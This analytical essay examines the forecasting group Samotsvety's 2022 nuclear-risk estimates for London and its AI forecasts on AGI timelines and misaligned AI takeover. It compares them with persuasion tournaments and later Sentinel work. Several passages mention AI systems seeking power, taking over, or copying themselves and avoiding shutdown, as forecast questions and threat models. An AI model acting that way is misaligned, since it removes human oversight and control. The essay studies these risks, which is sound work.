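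Yagudin and Sempere replied that two differences explained the gap. The first was that they had in mind readers who would leave at early warning signs, while Scoblic had understood the question as escaping after nuclear war had begun in Europe. He agreed that people who planned to leave early had a much better chance, but wondered how many would follow the plan and stay away for months. The second was a baseline of 0.38% a year for a US–Russian nuclear exchange, which the researcher Luisa Rodríguez had calculated as a plain average of earlier estimates. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%, and Scoblic accepted that using it would lower his estimate a bit.

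The reply is right about evacuation, which accounts for a factor of 2.8. Averaging explains less than the reply suggests, because Scoblic derived his 0.10% from his own figures for a conventional war and its escalation, not from Rodríguez's average. Neither point explains the largest difference, which is in the chance of a strike on London. Even with the group's evacuation figure, Scoblic's estimate is 132 micromorts, higher than any of the eight forecasts.

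Scoblic and Samotsvety disagreed about how likely a nuclear war would be to spread to London, given how little anyone knows. Scoblic thought 50% would not be an unreasonable starting point, and went up from there. Samotsvety replied that a nuclear war might be a one-off accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or spread to places like London. Complete ignorance would therefore mean 25% for each, and the last was less likely than that because both sides in the war would want to avoid destruction. Scoblic objected that one could make London's share as small as one liked by listing more ways for a war to stay contained. He was right, but his 50% depends just as much on how one divides up the possibilities.

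The exchange suggests that a specialist can improve a generalist group's premises without being able to supply its probabilities. Scoblic caught a factual error in the group's reasoning and showed that some questions were ambiguous. But when he asked other nuclear experts how likely a conventional war was to turn nuclear, their answers varied widely too. The group called his review "a good sign for us", partly because experts are generally more pessimistic. It took too much reassurance from this, because a group that expects experts to be too pessimistic can dismiss almost any warning from them.

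Scoblic also complained that counting the risk in micromorts and lost hours makes the apocalypse sound as minor as a short daily nap, and that policymakers would not take it seriously. A reader replied that the post was for people deciding whether to leave town, and that he had used it to advise friends. Scoblic had quoted James Acton, a nuclear-policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, as unable to estimate the probability of nuclear use even to an order of magnitude. A year into the war, Acton partly changed his mind, because officials already act on unstated guesses about the risk and would do better to state and debate them. But he wrote that they need the chance of first use under different policies rather than the chance of deaths in London.

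Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, argue that forecasting can help manage escalation. Hu, Kamel and Story (2026), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, report the results of a joint exercise by the Open Nuclear Network and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The estimated chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 was 1.3%, rising to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region.

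### The October update

By early October 2022, Ukraine was retaking territory, and Russia had begun a partial mobilisation and declared parts of Ukraine its own. Seven forecasters, four of whom had taken part in March, made new estimates. This time they started with the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

| Step | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
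| Nuclear conflict then spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| A weapon then hits London | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.019% | 0.36% |

The time window restarts at each step, so the first column covers up to three months. The group again thought that most readers would lose more by leaving than by staying, but recommended leaving if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. By its estimates, the chance of a strike on London would then rise from 0.019% to 0.36%. The 14% for London is lower than March's 18%, so the group had not moved towards Scoblic's view on the point he cared about most, although its membership and the wording had changed.

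In the published comments, one forecaster thought a nuclear weapon would achieve little on a front of about 1,000 kilometres and would alienate India as well as Russia's own elites. The same person cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasters should never go below 5% when a decision depends on one person, because outsiders can't see what that person knows or wants, though three of the seven forecasters did go below 5%. Another forecaster did not want to repeat the mistakes made before the invasion, when superforecasters relied too much on base rates and underestimated Putin's willingness to take risks.

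Samotsvety corrected its numbers a day later. Because the group had published every individual forecast, a reader was able to see that some aggregates didn't match them, and said so in the comments under the post. Sempere checked and found that his calculation had left out the last estimate.

The group also ran its own check by directly estimating the chance of a nuclear strike on London in October. The result was 0.066%, more than three times the 0.019% from multiplying the steps. Sempere thought the multiplied figure should have been higher, since it covers up to three months. The direct estimate also includes routes that bypass Ukraine, such as a false alarm, but the group put the chance of a strike on London without Russian nuclear use in Ukraine at only 0.006%, far too little to explain the difference. Sempere considered a threefold difference fairly normal for such small probabilities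 and trusted the multiplied steps more.

Even the multiplied figure depends on the order of the arithmetic. The group combined the seven forecasts for each step and then multiplied the results. Multiplying each forecaster's three probabilities first, and then trimming and combining the products, gives 0.012%.

### Keys's criticism

Dan Keys, commenting on the post, checked whether each forecaster's answers were consistent with one another. On nearly every question, the highest and lowest odds differed by a factor of more than 100. Two forecasters gave less than a 10% chance that, if nuclear conflict spread beyond Ukraine within a year, it would do so in the first month. Keys found this implausible because escalation would probably be quick. Four forecasters' direct estimates for London were 8 to 48 times the result of multiplying their own probabilities for each step. By his count, four of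 the seven forecasters failed at least two of his three checks. He concluded that the aggregation was mainly filtering out answers that people had not considered carefully, rather than combining different perspectives.

He was somewhat too harsh about the London estimates. If the published lists keep the forecasters in the same order, as his checks assume, the forecaster with the 48-fold mismatch gave London a 0.125% chance of being hit if Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and almost exactly the same chance overall. Those estimates are coherent for someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from something other than Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, and one published comment says most of the risk comes from accidental launches. The same explanation works for the forecaster with a 20-fold mismatch, but not for the other two.

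In their replies, group members largely conceded the point about process. One attributed the inconsistencies to working quickly, "in the style of an emergency response team". Another defended the month-to-year ratios, since a nuclear strike might shock everyone into negotiating, but said the group should have checked the mismatches beforehand and discussed them with the forecasters. That is the clearest sign on record that the October forecast did not go through a full cycle of forecasting, discussion and revision. Keys suggested asking the people with outlying numbers whether they stood by them, a step that RAND's Delphi questionnaires had included in the 1960s.

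### Whether the March forecast had been too low

The implied chance of a strike on London within a month rose from 0.012% (0.067% × 18%) in March to 0.019% in October. Members disagreed about whether this rise reflected badly on the earlier forecast.

Sempere thought it did, at least for himself. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Someone who gives an event 10% today but expects to give it 20% next month should already give it 20%. Sempere suspected that the group had not allowed enough for future surprises and should give probabilities closer to 50%. He also regretted dismissing a former senior US official who had told him there was a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year.

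Sempere's colleagues answered that the March forecast covered only that month, even though the group had also expressed it as an annual rate. They added that events might have followed one of the worst 10% or 20% of paths. Their argument was stronger than his. The martingale rule applies to successive forecasts of the same event, and a strike in March and a strike in the autumn are different events. Even for a single event, the rule excludes only predictable changes, and one rise doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. A steady upward drift over many questions would be evidence for his view, but one change by a factor of 1.6 between two panels that shared only four people is not.

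### Other forecasts of the same war

Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports forecasts on similar questions by 13 people chosen mainly for their records on the forecasting site Metaculus. They posted comments, discussed their numbers in two live sessions and could update at any time, so their procedure resembled Samotsvety's. On 24 March they gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia in 2022, with each side launching at least 100 warheads. They thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause.

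In October, UnHerd (2022) published forecasts from the Swift Centre, whose panel included superforecasters and finance professionals. About two of its forecasters were also on Samotsvety's panel, so the two sets of forecasts were not fully independent. A public crowd of 129 people answered a broader question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022).

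| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus professionals, 24 March | Nuclear detonation in Ukraine | Rest of 2022 | 1% or less |
| Samotsvety, early October | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | One month | 5.3% |
| Metaculus public forecast, early October | Nuclear detonation in Ukraine | Rest of 2022 | 7% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd | Russia tests or uses a nuclear weapon | 6 October to 6 November | 7.7% |
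| Swift Centre, in UnHerd, 17 October | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | To 30 April 2023 | 9% |

If the risk is constant, the Swift Centre's 9% is about 1.3% per 30 days, a quarter of Samotsvety's monthly figure. But Samotsvety's forecasters thought the danger was greatest in the first month. Their 16% for the year leaves about 1% for each later month, which gives a cumulative risk of roughly 7% by the end of 2022 and 11% by the end of April. Compared this way, the October forecasts of first use are close to each other. Samotsvety noted on 19 October that its numbers already felt dated, and that the additional forecasters it had since polled gave lower estimates.

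The forecasters disagreed more about what would follow. The Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* gives an 11% chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days of Russian use. Samotsvety gave a broader event, any spread of nuclear conflict beyond Ukraine, a 2.5% chance within a month and a 9.6% chance within a year. The Swift Centre's panel, also generalists, was therefore noticeably closer than Samotsvety to Scoblic's view that escalation is hard to control.

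### What the absence of nuclear use can show

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in the month or the year that the October forecast covered. This is only weak evidence about whether 5.3% was right. A month without nuclear use had a probability of 94.7% if the true chance of use was 5.3%, and 99.9% if it was 0.1%, as the lowest forecaster thought. The outcome therefore favours the lower number by a factor of only 1.05. The evidence against the highest forecasts is stronger. For the year, the 42% forecast implied a 58% chance of no nuclear use and the 0.5% forecast implied 99.5%, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by a factor of 1.7.

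The forecasts for the later steps, 2.5% for escalation and 14% for London, cannot be scored because they assumed that Russia had used a nuclear weapon, which has not happened. The advice to leave London after a first strike was based on these two forecasts.

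## The AI forecasts of 2022 and 2023, and what followed

In September 2022, between its two nuclear forecasts, Samotsvety published probabilities for AI events as late as 2100. The group had first held weekly discussions of Joe Carlsmith's report, which splits the path to an existential catastrophe (extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future) into six steps.

Hadshar, who later wrote up the AI results of a large forecasting tournament, lists Carlsmith's numbers for the first four steps. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that by 2070 people can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation. He then gives an 80% chance of strong incentives to use them, a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage. These multiply to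 about 14%, and the last two steps reduce that to about 5%.

Nearly all of Lifland's colleagues seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. He had expected them to be very sceptical. He mentioned their estimates in a book review, and a reader asked for the exact numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, separately asked for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lifland sent out a survey, and eleven members, including him, answered.

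| Question | All eleven | Range | Five who were not already committed effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 3% to 91.5% | 14% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 45% to 99.5% | 86% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10% to 70% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45% to 80% | 77% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4% to 98% | 23% |

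The first two questions, unlike the AGI questions, assume that no other catastrophe happens before the relevant kind of AI exists. AGI here means roughly AI that changes the world as much as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would. The last question covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, while the first covers only takeovers by AI with the wrong goals.

After weeks of shared reading, the members' forecasts still differed widely. On the takeover question, the highest odds were almost 350 times the lowest. It is unclear whether the meetings had changed anyone's forecast, because Lifland did not publish the figures members gave while discussing the report. He also left out rationales because the forecasters were short of time.

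Lifland also ranked sources of AI risk forecasts by how much weight he would give them. Individuals with excellent judgement who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith, came first, followed by Samotsvety and then an aggregate of superforecasters. He placed AI experts with good judgement but little forecasting practice fourth, though he was unsure about that. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers or to the public forecasts on Metaculus; he guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI there had done anything like the reading his colleagues had. He admitted that he was biased in ranking his own group above the superforecasters.

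### What the selection check shows

Lifland calculated the separate aggregate for five members to ease concerns about the group's ties to effective altruism. Most of the five had barely engaged with the movement before joining. Their estimate for takeover was 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group, so the other six must have averaged about 38% if one ignores trimming. The five also thought transformative AI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole group did, so the five and the six seem to have disagreed more about how dangerous the technology would be than about whether it would come.

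The gap is consistent with recruitment having raised the group's risk estimates, but it can't establish that. People with higher estimates may become effective altruists because they already find the arguments about AI convincing. The comparison also uses very few forecasts. If Lifland trimmed the five forecasts as he trimmed the eleven, the 14% comes from three people.

The five outsiders belonged to the same group by the time they answered, and several had become more involved in effective altruism since joining. If the discussions had led everyone to the same mistake, this check would not reveal it. A better test would be to ask the same questions of equally good forecasters who had never met the group.

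### January 2023: AGI by 2041

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, then asked Samotsvety to update its dates for a review of AI timelines. The group's members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss the dates, and the write-up lists eight individual forecasts.

This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test. Judges try in good faith to identify the AI, while human participants try to prove they are human. The participants are in the top 5% of the population for general knowledge and can consult experts. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the participants. Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become enormously valuable, and told forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

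The average probability of AGI by 2030 was 31%, with individual forecasts from 20% to 40%. The average was 63% for 2050 and 81% for 2100. Members also gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. These years average 2041, but two late answers, 2050 and 2060, raise the average. The other six are between 2034 and 2039.

The earlier forecast gave 32% by late 2042, and the September one gave about 50% by 2041, a bigger change than the write-up's phrase "a bit lower" suggests. The group gave several reasons for it. Members had spent more time thinking, including about whether they were mostly hearing one side's arguments. They had used the latest AI systems and seen what others were building with them, and Microsoft was negotiating a further investment in OpenAI worth billions. Some members still gave weight to methods based on how long people had tried and failed to build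 AGI, but the group as a whole had moved towards imagining progress year by year and asking what might slow it, such as a war over Taiwan.

Some of the change may come from the new definition. The September forecast defined AGI as AI that transforms the economy, while the January forecast defined it as AI that can pass for human in conversation, and an AI might do either first. Nobody answered both versions at the same meeting, so the forecasts don't show how much of the change came from forecasters revising their views.

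Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how much they trusted each one. Samotsvety's received an average weight of 0.40, ahead of Metaculus at 0.23 and a survey of AI researchers at 0.08. Epoch fitted a curve to each Samotsvety member's answers before combining them, so its figures for the group differ slightly, at 28% by 2030 and 50% by 2043. The weight is a sign of Samotsvety's reputation among people who study the subject, not a measure of its accuracy. The raters also weren't entirely independent of the group, since Yagudin had commented on Epoch's review and Samotsvety called Epoch's staff "our colleagues".

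### Two experiments in persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, ran two projects that recorded forecasts from both before and after discussion, which Samotsvety's write-ups leave out. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. A little over half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks, climate change or existential risk in general.

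The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and again after the organisers merged superforecaster and expert teams. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants wrote more than five million words of rationales throughout the tournament, and won cash prizes if teammates found their explanations useful. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, because the outcomes would take too long to arrive.

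The adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 was smaller and more intense. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

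| Event by 2100 | Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive (tournament) | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (collaboration) | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| | Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The tournament figures come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director. The experts' median halved, but Karger warned against attributing this to persuasion, because news during the tournament may also have changed people's forecasts. A reader of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so some of the change may be due to who stayed. In the collaboration, many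 participants did not attribute the changes in their forecasts to the arguments they had heard.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side in the tournament had changed the other's views much. They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

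Some of the tournament's debates were bad. Karger described an expert who relied on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who dismissed it as "one random philosopher's beliefs". Participants debated in comment threads. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Samotsvety's small weekly meetings avoid that problem.

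But poor conversation can't be the whole explanation, because in the collaboration each side could summarise the other's arguments well and still barely changed its estimates. The two sides also agreed on a good deal. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important thinking by 2100. They put the chance of a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30% and 40% respectively. They differed mainly on timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

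The organisers also looked for questions that would settle the dispute by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics gave a yes only about a 1% chance. One of the strongest questions would, on average, close 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the two sides.

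These people may have been unusually hard to persuade, since the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that a few weeks of discussion will bring forecasters closer to the truth about AI risk.

### Whose estimates deserve more trust

Samotsvety's 25% was for an AI takeover, which could happen without anyone being killed, while the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% was for human extinction. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that one group thought AI 66 times as dangerous. Superforecasters who doubted extinction argued that many people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, but those arguments give no reason to doubt a takeover.

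The closest match is in a survey after the tournament, which used almost the same definition of AGI as Samotsvety's September forecast. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and AI experts gave 6%. Samotsvety's 38% should be higher than these estimates because it covers all existential catastrophes, with no deadline, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

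The arguments for trusting the superforecasters are their record, their number and their distance from the community that worries most about AI. Within both tournament groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers also gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar notes, though, that superforecasters made these predictions well mainly because they could predict one another's answers, and they are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years.

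The experts knew the technology better, and this showed in their forecasts of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores 38 short-term questions from the tournament, superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

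Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-term accuracy had almost no relationship with their long-term risk estimates. The experts' better sense of AI progress is therefore a reason to take their timelines more seriously, but it does little to support their estimates of extinction risk.

Samotsvety had some of both advantages. Its members were excellent forecasters, most had read at least part of Carlsmith's report, and about five had some expertise in AI. But their record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. The tournament produced no evidence that skill on such questions carries over to forecasts about the end of the century, and eleven people from overlapping social circles are a much narrower sample than the tournament's participants.

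All of these numbers may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. When the institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. After seeing a list of rare events with their probabilities, the same people gave one in 30 million. Some were picking the lowest number on the list. Forecasters who regularly work with probabilities should be less swayed, but Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

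### Which forecasts can be scored

None of the September 2022 forecasts has reached its deadline. The 20-year AGI forecast runs to 2042, and the takeover forecast to 2100. The January forecast of AGI by 2030 can be scored early only if AGI arrives before the deadline. On a scale from 0 to 1, its Brier score would be 0.48 if AGI arrives in time and 0.10 if it does not.

Members also named the year by which they thought AGI had a 10% chance of arriving. By December 2026, six of the eight had reached or passed their year. Even if AGI has not arrived, that is only weak evidence against their forecasts, because each member thought it 90% likely that AGI wouldn't arrive by the year they named. Deciding whether AGI has arrived is harder. Judging the definition "in spirit" avoids silly technicalities, but it gives nobody the authority to settle the question.

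Progress so far favours the shorter timelines. Tournament participants repeatedly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, and Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had a model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous to release. The tournament defined advanced AI by a list of capabilities instead of a Turing test, and the median date was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. A model in Epoch's review that relied on the history of failed attempts put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 6%. Samotsvety's decision in January 2023 to rely less on such methods now looks sensible. Faster progress is much weaker evidence for the 25% chance of takeover, which also depends on the systems' goals and how people respond.

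### From distant AI risks to weekly warnings

In October 2024 seven Samotsvety members made forecasts over a shorter horizon, estimating the chance that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Six of them answered for AI, giving 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The aggregate for AI was 10%, below war at 23%, natural pandemics at 22% and "the unexpected", meaning anything not on the list, at 21%.

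One comment shows how a member reached 40%. It gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it does and 20% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

That calculation counts wars fought with AI. In another comment, a member asks whether wars that AI causes should count at all, so some of the fortyfold range may come from members answering different questions. One member admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20%. Samotsvety published the comments with the numbers, so readers can see these problems, which they could not do with the September 2022 forecast.

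By then Sempere had begun to doubt that forecasters could predict much about AI in the long run. In his history of Sentinel, an organisation he set up to watch for global catastrophes, he writes that forecasting works much better over short periods and works less well when nobody knows the right question to ask. He had also become more sceptical of AI doom. He and Yagudin had predicted the invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and made roughly $19,000 on prediction markets, but were disappointed not to have helped more people get out. Sentinel would pair forecasters with volunteers ready to act on a warning.

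Sentinel's forecasters include several from Samotsvety. Software collects millions of news items a week, and AI models sort them. The human forecasters then discuss the most worrying items and estimate probabilities. In November 2025 Sentinel had five part-time forecasters and was spending about $85,000 a year on forecasting. Its response team has done less, and Sentinel describes it as "somewhat inactive".

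Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, gives a typical set of estimates from 20 April. Governments and banks were worried about Claude Mythos, and the team put the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year at 14%, with individual forecasts from 5% to 25%. Members cited three email worms of the early 2000s as attacks that had done that much damage. The team also considered a pact between US states to elect the president by popular vote, and gave a 2% chance of an American civil war by 2030 if the pact took effect and 1.6% if it did not. The brief mentions that one forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7%, which readers could not tell from the team's figures.

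The cyberattack forecast can be scored in April 2027, decades before the takeover forecast. But the brief, like Samotsvety's write-ups, gives only one set of numbers for each question.
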